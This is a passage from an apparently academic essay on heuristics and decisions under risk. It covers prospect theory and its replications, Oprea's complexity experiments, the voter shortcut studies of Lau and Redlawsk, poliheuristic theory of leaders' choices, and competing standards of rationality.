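| Chance | Sure gain as good as a chance of winning $100 | Sure loss as bad as a chance of losing $100 |
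|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $8 |
| 25% | $25 | $23.50 |
| 50% | $36 | $42 |
| 75% | $52 | $63 |
| 95% | $78 | $84 |

The students valued a 5 per cent chance of winning at nearly three times its average pay-off, but a 95 per cent chance at much less than its average. For losses, their attitude to risk reversed. They would pay $8 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, which is more than the average loss of $5, but less than $95 to avoid a 95 per cent chance. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four tendencies, which Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. The two researchers thought people buy both lottery tickets and insurance partly because they give small chances too much weight.

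Individual answers were much less orderly than the medians. When the students valued the same gambles again in a later session, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55.

### Problems 3 and 4

In Problem 3 of their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds and 3,000 for certain, and 80 per cent took the 3,000. In Problem 4, they offered a choice between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, and 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000.

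Problem 4 is Problem 3 with both chances divided by four. Under expected utility, this division can't change which option is better, so anyone who takes the 3,000 in one problem should take it in the other. The 1992 settings give a different result:

| Option | Weight | Value of the prize | Total, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 |
| Certain 3,000 | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
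| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.261 | 1,478 | 385 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 |

In both problems, choosing 4,000 over 3,000 means accepting a probability one-fifth lower. In the model, the larger prize has 29 per cent more value, which makes up for a loss of up to 22 per cent in decision weight. Going from certainty to 80 per cent reduces the weight by 39 per cent, so the model predicts that people will choose the sure 3,000. Going from 25 to 20 per cent reduces it by only 10 per cent, so the model predicts that they will choose the chance of 4,000.

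The formula predicts both choices correctly, using parameters estimated from other people's choices between other gambles. But this isn't an independent test, because Kahneman and Tversky designed the theory to explain choices like these.

The formula also describes only the choices, not the thinking behind them. A person who used it to decide would have to raise each prize to a power and transform each chance before multiplying, which is more work than expected utility requires. A researcher following Simon would still ask what people look at, what they compare and when they stop. Choices in the two problems don't show this, because the priority heuristic predicts the same choices by different steps.

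### How much worse is a loss?

Loss aversion explains why most people refuse an even chance of winning or losing the same amount. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large the gain would have to be for them to accept the bet. The median answer was $61 for a possible loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150, roughly twice the loss each time.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether people want this extra compensation for losses in particular or for any worse outcome. The students started with an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. If the possible loss grew by $30, they wanted the possible gain to grow by $62. The researchers then added $70 to every outcome, which turned the first gamble into an even chance of winning $50 or $120. Now the students wanted only $29 more on the larger prize to make up for $30 less on the smaller one. A theory based on final wealth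 has great difficulty explaining why adding as little as $70 would halve the compensation they wanted.

The well-known figure of 2.25 is uncertain. With every parameter set to its median, the formula requires a gain of about $274 to balance an even chance of losing $100, well above the $202 the students asked for. In 2024, Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the average at 1.96. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart took the raw choices from a smaller set of experiments on gambles, fitted the same model to all of them, and got 1.31. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which studies researchers include and how they fit the model.

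Walasek and Stewart argued in 2015 that loss aversion depends on the amounts people have recently seen. They found loss aversion in groups whose possible gains ranged higher than their possible losses, and the opposite in groups whose losses ranged higher. In 2021, Quentin André and Bart de Langhe pointed out that the groups had judged different gambles. The effect disappeared when they compared only the gambles every group had seen.

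### Nineteen countries

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) reports the largest direct test of the 1979 results. The researchers gave 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The money was imaginary, as in 1979, and the sums were adjusted to local incomes. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the problems and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems. But within individual countries, 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than the originals.

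The preference originally found in Problem 4 did not replicate. People split almost evenly between the two gambles, with 51 per cent choosing the chance of 4,000. They were still far more willing to choose the 4,000 than in Problem 3, and this difference appeared in every country. The theory correctly predicted how choices change between the two problems, but the 1992 settings overstate the preference in Problem 4.

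The least reliable finding was the reflection effect, in which people who are cautious about gains gamble when the same amounts are losses. It appeared in 73 per cent of the tests across countries. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a later replication of several well-known experiments, includes one of Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 problems about gains and losses. Eighty-four per cent of people chose cautiously for gains and 56 per cent for losses. More people gambled over losses than over gains, as the theory predicts, but most people still chose cautiously in both cases.

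Ruggeri and colleagues also found that prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of pairs of answers, and expected utility for 44 per cent. The 91 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who answered by tossing coins would fit prospect theory 75 per cent of the time. Of the four ways to answer Problems 3 and 4, two fit expected utility, and therefore some version of prospect theory too, and a third fits prospect theory alone. The better evidence is that 47 per cent of the pairs fitted only prospect theory and 9 per cent fitted neither theory, whereas coin tosses would have made these two figures equal.

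### Prediction contests

A theory that explains past results well can still predict new ones badly, especially if researchers chose the problems to illustrate the theory. Ido Erev and colleagues addressed this by running contests. In a 2017 paper, they first reproduced 14 known anomalies, including Allais's, in a single experiment. They then released results from a further set of problems, invited other researchers to submit models, and scored the models on problems nobody had seen.

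The best entries were versions of the organisers' own model, called BEAST, which has no value function or weighting function. In BEAST, a person estimates the average pay-off of each option fairly accurately and then imagines a few ways it might turn out. Sometimes the person imagines outcomes according to the stated odds. At other times they lean towards the worst case, treat every outcome as equally likely, or consider only whether they win or lose. Treating every outcome as equally likely gives an unlikely prize too much influence, so BEAST can predict some of the same choices as prospect theory.

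The organisers also let people see the results of their choices, which weakened or reversed the tendency to give rare outcomes too much weight. Weights estimated from one-off choices with stated odds may therefore be a poor guide to how people act when they learn the odds from experience.

A program that combined psychological theory with machine learning won a second contest in 2018. It used BEAST's predictions as one of its inputs. Ori Plonsky and colleagues reported in 2025 that it also outperformed dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Even with plenty of data, the program predicted better when it included the theory.

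The contest data can also show how many different rules a model needs. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, listed eight simple rules for choosing between two gambles. They include picking the gamble with the better worst case, picking the one with the higher most likely prize, following the most striking difference between the pay-offs (salience), and avoiding the largest possible regret. Seror added two more rules, one that always picks the left option and one that always picks the right, so that every choice fits at least one rule. Seror then assigned each of a person's choices to a rule that would have produced it, using as few rules as possible, and measured how concentrated the assignments were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

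The 686 people in the 2018 data, who made at least 400 choices each, scored 0.545 on average. The left and right rules alone would give about 0.52, so the other six added only 0.028. Even so, 61.5 per cent of people made choices that were more concentrated on a few rules than a fitted version of prospect theory would produce, and 52.9 per cent made choices more concentrated than BEAST would produce. Salience alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the extra concentration. Salience and the most likely prize together accounted for 71 per cent, and adding regret raised this to 82 per cent.

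However, the results depend on the problems. When Seror allowed for the games people happened to get, the 61.5 per cent fell to 23 per cent. In the data from the 2015 contest, the extra concentration was only 0.006. There is some evidence that a few simple rules shape these choices, but they don't account for most of what people do in such experiments.

### Models that learn from choices

Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment. Researchers usually propose a formula and then test it, but this team had a computer search for one. When the formula had to value each gamble separately, the search produced curves much like those of prospect theory. A neural network that could use any feature of both gambles predicted choices better once it had enough data. People therefore seem to treat a prize or a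 probability differently depending on what they are comparing it with. The team captured much of this with a model that mixes two value functions and two weighting functions differently for different problems.

Some of what the network learned may apply only to its particular participants. Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that when one gamble dominated the other, people in this online experiment split unusually evenly between the two, which suggests that many were choosing carelessly. Adding random errors to a network trained on a laboratory experiment made it predict the online choices much better.

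To model more than gambles, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) took Meta's language model Llama and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well in experiments with new cover stories and in some new kinds of task.

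Centaur has 70 billion adjustable numbers, so its success doesn't explain how people choose. But researchers can use it to find where their own explanations fall short. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from experts of differing reliability. Another language model analyzed the choices and generated the hypothesis that people took the product with more positive ratings and broke ties by following the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not, and used them to revise the rule. The new version predicted about as well as Centaur and was simple enough to understand.

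### Gambles without risk

None of these models can establish why people value gambles as they do. Someone who gives up $14 for a 5 per cent chance of $100 may like long shots, or may find it hard to work out what the chance is worth.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to separate the two by removing the risk. In the main experiment, 184 people valued sets of 100 boxes. One set had $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the ordinary version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the other version, called a mirror, the experimenter opened all 100 boxes and paid the average, which for this set is $22.50 for certain. A person's taste for risk can't affect what a mirror is worth, so valuing this one at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

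People made the same mistakes with mirrors as with gambles. They undervalued sets with $25 in 75 or 90 boxes and overvalued those with $25 in 10 or 25, and the pattern reversed when the boxes contained losses. This fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong for mirrors as for gambles. Loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong, even though it meant turning down a certain gain, such as the $2 from a mirror with $14 in half the boxes and a $10 loss in the other half.

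People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued gambles further from their average pay-off (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14 per cent showed the pattern for gambles but not for mirrors, which is what prospect theory would predict if it described attitudes to risk. Oprea concluded that the pattern arises largely because anything made of many parts is hard to value. He cites Simon's 1955 paper for the idea that people turn to an easier procedure when the proper one takes too much effort. Arithmetic wasn't the main difficulty, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. The pattern was stronger in people who decided quickly or gave inconsistent answers.

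Tversky and Kahneman had rejected a similar explanation in 1992. They cited an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at three times its average pay-off. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that such departures "cannot be rationalized in terms of the cost of thinking". The result is good evidence that the students weren't just avoiding effort, but weaker evidence that they didn't find the task difficult, because a small chance is no easier to value when the prize is large.

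When Oprea ran his experiment with 113 university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker for both gambles and mirrors. The results for mirrors also resembled those for gambles less closely, with the fourfold pattern 82 per cent as strong for mirrors as for gambles and loss aversion only 54 per cent as strong.

### Difficulty or confusion?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, argue that many participants misunderstood the mirrors. Three-quarters of participants answered at least one comprehension question wrongly, and the sample chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The quarter who answered every question correctly mostly valued mirrors correctly, but still valued gambles as prospect theory predicts.

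Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that people made fewer errors as they went along. He also objected to the critics' use of medians. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average value given to a mirror still differed from the correct one in every task, in the direction prospect theory predicts. Their errors in valuing mirrors still predicted how they valued gambles.

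Both descriptions of the data can be true. Suppose four in five people value a mirror correctly and the fifth picks a number at random between $0 and $25, for an average of $12.50. The median answer is then correct for every mirror, but the average answer is $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for one worth $22.50. Small amounts look overvalued and large ones undervalued because random answers are mostly too high for small amounts and mostly too low for large ones. Oprea himself cites a proof by Pavlo Blavatskyy that random errors confined to the range of possible prizes are enough to produce the fourfold pattern.

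The dispute is therefore partly about what to call these errors. The critics attribute them to confusing instructions, while Oprea attributes them to the difficulty of the task. The correlation between people's behavior in the mirrors and in the gambles doesn't show which explanation is right, since people who are careless or confused in one task are likely to be so in the other.

Oprea's results still make it unsafe to treat the price someone puts on a gamble as a direct measure of their taste for risk. But the people who understood the rules best treated gambles and mirrors most differently, so difficulty with adding up boxes probably isn't the whole explanation. The rest isn't necessarily a taste for risk, because risk can itself make a problem harder. In 2019, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa found that people in a bidding task made a common mistake 20 percentage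 points less often when the experimenters replaced an uncertain value with its average.

### Putting a price on complexity

Other researchers have built the difficulty into the formula. Indira Puri's *Simplicity and Risk* (2025) proposes that people dislike gambles with many possible outcomes. As *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes an early version of the theory, the value of a gamble is

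$$V = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) - C(n)$$

where *n* is the number of possible outcomes and the cost *C* rises with *n*.

This is enough to explain Problems 3 and 4 without decision weights. Suppose utility is just the amount of money, and the model subtracts 300 from the value of a gamble with two outcomes and nothing from a sure thing. In Problem 3, the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 is worth 3,200 − 300 = 2,900, so the person takes the certain 3,000. In Problem 4, both options have two outcomes and lose the same 300, so the person takes the one with the higher average, the chance of 4,000.

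But the cost doesn't depend on the size of the prizes. The same person would turn down a free coin toss to win 500, because its average of 250 is less than the cost. The formula also allows people to prefer a dominated gamble that has fewer outcomes. Oprea cites several experiments in which people departed further from the average pay-off when gambles had more outcomes, which gives some support to the idea that people dislike complexity in general.

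*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) measures a gamble's complexity by how far it is from a sure outcome. By this measure, a 99 per cent chance of $100 is simpler than a 50 per cent chance, although both gambles have two outcomes. This seems more realistic than counting outcomes, but the measure is related to ordinary measures of spread. The more closely they are related, the harder it is to tell a dislike of complexity from a dislike of risk.

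*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) shows that predictions about insurance deductibles and event splitting (listing one outcome as two) also depend on how a model measures the cost of complexity. Splitting an outcome should make a gamble less attractive if people count lines, but should change nothing if they count distinct outcomes.

Birnbaum's urns are hard to explain by counting either prizes or lines. The two urns had the same number of each in both the short and the split descriptions, so they were equally complex by either count, yet splitting the lines changed which urn most people chose. People seem to have had trouble comparing the two urns rather than understanding either one alone. Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt's measure of complexity, which they estimated from people's choices, allows for this. According to *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*,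 the measure depends most on how much the pay-offs of the two gambles differ from one state of the world to the next.

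## Do voters and political leaders decide this way?

People who choose between gambles in an experiment usually know the prizes and the odds, but voters have to find out for themselves what the candidates stand for, and most don't try very hard. Lau and Redlawsk report that only one in three Americans can name their senators or their representative, and barely half can name the best-known cabinet members.

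### Why shortcuts appealed to political scientists

Classical theories of democracy assume that citizens are informed, so they have trouble explaining why democracies seem to work fairly well despite this ignorance. One explanation is that mistakes cancel out. If uninformed people choose at random between two candidates, their votes split about evenly and the informed voters decide the result. But a misleading news story can push many people toward the same candidate, and then their mistakes don't cancel out.

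The other explanation comes from research on heuristics. A voter who knows only a candidate's party can guess the candidate's views on tax, defence and abortion. By 2001 many political scientists thought that shortcuts like this made up for voters' ignorance. Lau and Redlawsk called this view "the new conventional wisdom" and complained that their colleagues had mostly assumed it was true.

The political scientist Larry Bartels found in 1996 that informed and uninformed voters who were otherwise alike voted differently. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij calls such differences information effects. He argues that they count against the idea that shortcuts compensate for ignorance, because if shortcuts did, the two groups would vote the same way. But surveys of voters' knowledge and choices don't show how anybody reached a decision.

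### An election on a screen

In 1981 John Herstein studied voting with an information board like the ones psychologists had used to study how people choose flats and groceries. The board held 45 facts about each of two invented candidates, on cards that people could turn over in any order. Surprisingly, people seldom looked up a candidate's party, and those who did usually looked late. Redlawsk and Lau attributed this to the board's design. Every fact was easy to get and there was no time limit, so nobody needed to use party as a shortcut. Also, anyone who looked up one candidate's party could work out the other's.

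Lau and Redlawsk therefore built a moving board, on which labels such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down a computer screen, six visible at a time. Participants could click on a label to read the information behind it, but the scrolling continued while they read, so they usually came back to a new set of labels. The researchers set how often each type of information appeared to match newspaper coverage of the 1988 presidential campaign, which made polls easier to find than detailed policies. Every so often, a 20-second advertisement took over the screen. The computer recorded which items participants opened and when.

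Participants registered as Democrats or Republicans and followed a 22-minute primary campaign with six invented candidates, two from one party and four from the other. They voted in their own party's primary, then followed a 12-minute general election campaign between two candidates and voted again. The four experiments included 657 people aged 18 to 84, none of them current college students.

### Five shortcuts

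Lau and Redlawsk looked for five shortcuts that voters might use. Party and ideology labels let voters guess a candidate's positions. Endorsements let them rely on the judgement of a group they trust. Polls help them rule out candidates with little chance of winning. A photograph shows a candidate's age, sex and race, and voters may use the representativeness heuristic to judge from it how much the candidate resembles their idea of a leader.

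| Shortcut | People who used it | Share of all items opened | Share of the relevant items that people opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 98% | 9.2% | 83% |
| Ideology | 93% | 4.6% | 63% |
| Endorsements | 97% | 10.4% | 42% |
| Polls | 98% | 12.1% | 37% |
| Appearance | 95% | 6.7% | 69% |

Here, "used" means only that a person opened at least two items of that type. The five types made up 43 per cent of the items people opened, but Lau and Redlawsk acknowledge that random clicking would have produced much the same shares. Opening an item also doesn't prove that it affected the decision. Better evidence comes from a later task, in which participants judged where the candidates stood on several issues. People who had used party, ideology and endorsements more were more accurate about positions they had never looked up, so they seem to have used the labels to fill in gaps.

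Politically expert participants relied more on ideology and endorsements, while novices relied more on appearance. Everyone used all five shortcuts much more on the scrolling board than on a still one, as the researchers had predicted. People used endorsements and polls more in a primary with two candidates than in one with four, although the researchers had expected more shortcuts with four, so a harder choice doesn't always lead people to use more shortcuts.

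### What counts as a correct vote?

To find out whether shortcuts help, researchers need a standard for a good vote. Lau and Redlawsk call a vote correct if it matches what the voter would have chosen with full information, given the voter's own values. They estimated this from a questionnaire that participants filled in before the campaign. If a participant looked up an attribute, such as policy on crime, for at least two candidates, the researchers assumed that it mattered to that person. Let *K* be the set of these attributes, and let *v*ₖ(*c*) be how well candidate *c* suits the voter on attribute *k*, from −1 to 1. The candidate's score is the average

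$$E(c) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} v_k(c)$$

and the correct vote is for the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a voter looks up Martin's and Walker's positions on crime and taxes but reads nothing about Singer. Martin scores 0.8 for fit with the voter on crime and −0.2 on taxes, an average of 0.3. Walker scores 0.1 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. If Singer would have scored 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.5, the correct vote is for Singer, whom the voter never considered.

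This standard allows for different political views, since a socialist and a libertarian can both vote correctly for opposite candidates, but it counts every attribute in *K* equally. A voter who cares about abortion far more than anything else may reasonably vote on that issue alone and still be counted as wrong. People may also look something up out of curiosity, and full information might change their values as well as their choice. *When Networks Mislead* (2025), a computer simulation of how partisans influence each other, defines a correct vote as the choice each voter would make under perfect information. This definition is easy to apply in a simulation because the researchers set the voters' preferences themselves.

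Lau and Redlawsk had a partial check. In two experiments, after the vote, they gave participants complete information about the candidate they had chosen and a close rival, then asked which they would have picked had they known it all. The two measures gave very similar results, which is reassuring, although some people may have stuck with their first choice to avoid admitting a mistake.

### Experts and novices

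In the primaries, experts who relied heavily on shortcuts were 20 per cent more likely to vote correctly than experts who didn't. Among novices, heavy use lowered the chance of a correct vote by almost 21 per cent. Experts who made little use of shortcuts did no better than novices. A likely reason is that a label is only as useful as a person's knowledge of it. An expert can infer much more about a candidate's probable views from the label "Republican" than a novice can.

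These results cover only party, ideology and endorsements. The researchers had made the candidates roughly level in the polls and fairly similar in appearance, so those two shortcuts couldn't have helped anyone much.

Party labels can also mislead experts. In one general election, some participants faced an opposing candidate whose views were typical of the party, and others faced one who was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others. When the candidate was typical, relying on party raised experts' chance of voting correctly from about 55 to 81 per cent. When the candidate was unusual, relying on party lowered it from 77 to 58 per cent. The reversal was statistically reliable, but it came from only 178 people, and the full set of predictors did not explain correct voting significantly better than chance.

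Nobody told participants which shortcuts to use, so the experiments can't prove that shortcuts caused the difference between experts and novices. Novices who rely heavily on labels may be less interested or more confused than other novices in ways the questionnaire missed. Survey evidence from real presidential elections doesn't always show that expertise makes shortcuts work better.

### Four ways to choose a candidate

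In their 2005 paper, Redlawsk and Lau moved from studying single shortcuts to studying whole decision strategies, which they distinguished by how much and how evenly people searched for information.

A voter using the rational strategy gathers a lot of information and looks up the same things about every candidate, as weighted adding requires. A confirmatory voter learns the candidates' parties early and then reads mostly about their own party's candidates. This description comes from *The American Voter* (1960), which traced party loyalty largely to upbringing. A fast and frugal voter (the term is borrowed from Gigerenzer) compares all the candidates on a few attributes. An intuitive voter looks up little, and learns more about some candidates than others, as someone satisficing or eliminating candidates would.

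The 2006 book that followed makes the same argument at length. In the chapter *A New Theory of Voter Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk (2006) wrote that nearly all earlier models of voting had assumed one of the first two strategies. They saw no reason why people should escape the ordinary limits of human thinking when they vote.

The estimates in the 2005 paper imply these chances of a correct vote for a typical voter, with two candidates to choose from:

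| Strategy | Information | Spread across candidates | Primary | General election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Much | Even | 52% | 57% |
| Confirmatory | Much | Uneven | 49% | 74% |
| Fast and frugal | Little | Even | 69% | 71% |
| Intuitive | Little | Uneven | 72% | 77% |
| Unclassified | Middling | Either | 59% | 55% |

Redlawsk and Lau concluded that the rational strategy was usually the least effective. It came last of the four in the general election and second to last in the primary, where confirmatory voters did worst because they couldn't use party to choose between candidates of the same party. But the drop from 59 to 52 per cent could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer that thorough voters gained nothing detectable from their extra reading, and that intuitive voters did reliably better than unclassified ones in both elections.

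A separate estimate covers primaries with four candidates, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. It gives rational voters a 31 per cent chance of voting correctly, intuitive voters 48 per cent and fast and frugal voters 58 per cent. But in the general election, experts who used the rational strategy did about 4 per cent better than unclassified voters, while novices who used it did about 10 per cent worse.

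### Why did the thorough voters do no better?

Redlawsk and Lau's explanation is overload. They argue that people who take in more information than they can handle forget the excess and also become confused about the rest. They tested several of the other explanations that colleagues suggested.

Perhaps they had counted too many people as rational, since a person only had to do more searching than 55 per cent of participants. They raised the threshold to 65 and then 75 per cent. Rational voters in the primary then rose only to the level of unclassified voters, and the general election results hardly changed.

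A more serious possibility is that the standard of correctness favours people who read little, because it is much easier to compare candidates correctly on two attributes than on twenty. Redlawsk and Lau therefore rescored every vote using all the available information, whether or not the voter had wanted it. In the primary, rational voters did somewhat worse by this standard. In the general election, they now did significantly better than unclassified voters, but their advantage was only about half that of the other three groups. So the scoring explains part of the result in the general election, but apparently none of it in the primary.

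Rational voters also did better when they looked up one attribute for several candidates in a row than when they read about one candidate at a time. This makes sense if comparing candidates is the hard part, since a person who reads about Martin's tax policy just before Walker's doesn't have to remember it for long.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. First, being torn between candidates may lead voters both to read more and to make more mistakes, whatever strategy they use. The researchers allowed for how difficult people said the choice was, but people may not report this accurately. Second, nobody had time to finish the rational strategy. In Payne's simulations of choices under time pressure, weighted adding did badly when it was cut short, and these voters were in much the same position. The experiments are therefore good evidence against trying to read everything in a short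 campaign, but they don't show that a voter with unlimited time would do better to read less.

### From the screen to the polling station

Mock campaigns leave out a lot of what happens in real ones. Participants had never heard of the candidates, while real voters have often watched one of theirs govern for years. Participants also had only about half an hour and nobody to talk to. Lau and Redlawsk acknowledge this, but point out that people took the task seriously. Some cheered when their candidate won, and only three of more than 600 called the candidates very unrealistic.

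When they applied their standard to surveys of US presidential elections, they estimated that about 75 per cent of voters had voted correctly. Guessing between two candidates would give 50 per cent, so this is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The estimate also comes from the elections where shortcuts are easiest to find. As *The more you know* points out, party labels and a record in office are often unavailable in primaries and local elections, which researchers have studied less.

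Some of the laboratory findings have support outside the laboratory. Goubin, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Education in Political Information Processing and Correct Voting*, used a national election survey and a new experiment. They found that more educated people had more political expertise and were in turn more likely to vote correctly. If this is right, people with less education are less well represented even when they vote.

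Researchers can now measure voters' strategies without a mock campaign. Lau, Kleinberg and Ditonto (2018), in *Measuring Voter Decision Strategies in Political Behavior and Public Opinion Research*, developed a questionnaire on how people decide and gave it to more than 6,500 respondents. The questionnaire has separate scales for rational, confirmatory, and fast and frugal voting, for relying on heuristics, and for going with one's gut. People's answers predicted the strategies they used when researchers recorded their searches for information. The questionnaire makes large surveys possible, but it relies on people knowing how they decide.

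The best evidence from real ballots on where voters stop reading comes from Tokyo's local elections, where households receive a pamphlet about the candidates and a lottery decides who appears on which page. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (Haruhara, 2026) analysed 165 of these elections, which averaged about 51 candidates. Candidates on the front page were about 4 percentage points more likely to win than those on the inside pages, and because of the lottery, this can't simply be because they were better candidates. Each additional candidate increased the front-page advantage by about 0.3 points by making the pamphlet longer.

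Voters can keep the pamphlet at home for days, so the result isn't due to a rush at the polling station or a 22-minute limit. One would expect this result if some voters were satisficing. But some may only have glanced at the front page, and it is impossible to tell from the vote totals who satisficed and who barely looked.

Polls are harder to interpret, because voters who respond to them may not be using a shortcut. In Peru's 2026 general election, logistical failures delayed voting at thirteen polling places in southern Lima, where roughly 55,000 registered voters could cast their ballots after partial results were public. Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026), in *Information and voting*, compared these places with similar ones that had voted on time. In their model, voters become more likely to support a candidate who turns out to have a better chance than they thought, and that candidate's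 party also gains in the legislative vote. Support for each party's legislative list did move in the same direction as support for its presidential candidate, but by less. Yet even someone who has studied every candidate may still look at early results to avoid wasting a vote on one who can't win.

### How leaders choose

Presidents, too, may simplify their decisions, even though they have staff to gather information. *Political Leadership and Decision Analysis* (Brulé, Mintz and DeRouen, 2013) reviews several accounts of how they might do so. In one, leaders satisfice, as in Simon's model. In another, the routines of government departments limit the options before a leader sees them. Graham Allison argued that President Kennedy blockaded Cuba in 1962 partly because the navy had a plan for a blockade, while a "surgical" air strike was not a routine option.

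The political scientist Alex Mintz combined elimination with fuller comparison in what he called poliheuristic theory. Mintz, Geva and Derouen (1994), in *Mathematical models of foreign policy decision-making*, presented it as an alternative to both the rational model and Simon's. Leaders first discard any option that would do them unacceptable political damage, however good it is in other ways. They then compare the remaining options more analytically. In simple notation, a leader chooses the option *a* that solves

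$$\max_{a\,:\,P(a) \ge k} \; \sum_i w_i\, x_i(a)$$

where *P*(*a*) is how option *a* scores politically, *k* is the lowest score the leader will accept, and the sum is the familiar weighted total.

Suppose a president can withdraw from a conflict, impose sanctions or order air strikes. Withdrawal scores 2 out of 10 politically, 9 militarily and 9 economically. Sanctions score 6, 5 and 5, and air strikes score 7, 6 and 4. With equal weights, withdrawal has the highest total, 20, against 17 for air strikes and 16 for sanctions. But a president who won't accept a political score below 5 rules out withdrawal at once and orders the strikes.

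Researchers have applied the theory to many decisions. Mintz's examples in *Applied Decision Analysis* include Ronald Reagan's intervention in Grenada, Bill Clinton's decision on Kosovo and both American wars against Iraq, as well as decisions by Chinese, Soviet, Turkish and Iranian leaders. The range is impressive because it includes autocrats, who face no free elections but can still lose power.

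Case studies are weak tests of poliheuristic theory, however. A historian who knows that a president rejected withdrawal can nearly always find a political reason for it. A president who used a weighted sum, but gave politics a very large weight, would also have made many of the same choices. To tell the two apart, researchers need an option that falls just short politically but is far better in every other way. A weighted sum can favour such an option, but under poliheuristic theory leaders will reject it. Experimenters can construct that choice, and some have tested the theory in the laboratory, but it seldom occurs in history.

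It is also hard to tell where the first stage ends. Redlawsk and Lau thought voters, too, might narrow the field with a simple rule and then compare the finalists carefully. They had a record of every item their participants opened, which is much more evidence than historians get from memoirs and minutes, but they still found no good way to tell when a person had switched from one stage to the other.

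## Are people who rely on heuristics irrational?

A voter who chooses by party label ignores information they could have used, and so does a president who rules out a policy because it would be unpopular. Whether this makes them irrational depends on the standard. Tversky and Kahneman compared people's answers with known facts and with the rules of logic and probability. Gigerenzer and his colleagues ask how well a rule works in the environment where people use it. Resource-rational analysts ask whether anyone could have done better with the same limited computing power.

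### Three standards

Tversky and Kahneman didn't claim that people are generally irrational, and they thought heuristics were usually helpful. In 1996 they denied relying only on probability theory to identify errors. By their count, only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article concern the probability of a single event. Several of the others are errors about facts that anyone can check, such as how many United Nations members are African.

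Gigerenzer's group calls a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which people use it. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, distinguish coherence (a person's judgements are consistent with each other) from correspondence (they match the world). Someone who believes that cities get smaller in alphabetical order makes coherent judgements about their size, but will be wrong about half the time.

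Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), give the example of a baseball player catching a high ball. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant. This takes them to where the ball lands, even if they ignore the wind and the ball's spin. The same rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat, so whether it is rational depends on the situation in which people use it.

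Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the third position in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). A researcher lists the procedures *M* that a mind could use for a task, estimates what each costs in time and effort, and finds the best one:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} \left\{ E[u(m)] - E[c(m)] \right\}$$

Here *u*(*m*) is the value of the results that procedure *m* produces in the person's usual environment, *c*(*m*) measures the time and effort needed to run it, and *E* means the average. The researcher then checks whether people behave as *m*\* predicts.

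Suppose someone estimates a price by starting from an anchor that is £32 too low. Each adjustment halves the error but takes effort worth 3p, and every pound of remaining error costs the person 1p. The first adjustment saves 16p, the next 8p and the next 4p, but a fourth would save only 2p. The best procedure is therefore to stop after three, which leaves the estimate £4 too low. Removing this bias would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth. Lieder and Griffiths think many known biases arise in this way.

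### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer's best-known evidence comes from a heuristic called take-the-best. It resembles the lexicographic rule for choosing a flat, but it is for questions with right answers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested it on the question of which of two German cities has more people. The person uses cues, which are facts that hint at the answer, and ranks them by validity. If a cue points to the right city *C* times and the wrong one *W* times, its validity is

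$$v = \frac{C}{C+W}$$

The steps are:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, recall what you know about them on the most valid cue.
3. If you know that one city has the feature, and don't know that the other has it too, choose the first city. Otherwise, try the next cue.
4. If you run out of cues, guess.

| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs in which only one city has the feature |
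|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | 2% |
| Former exposition site | 91% | 25% |
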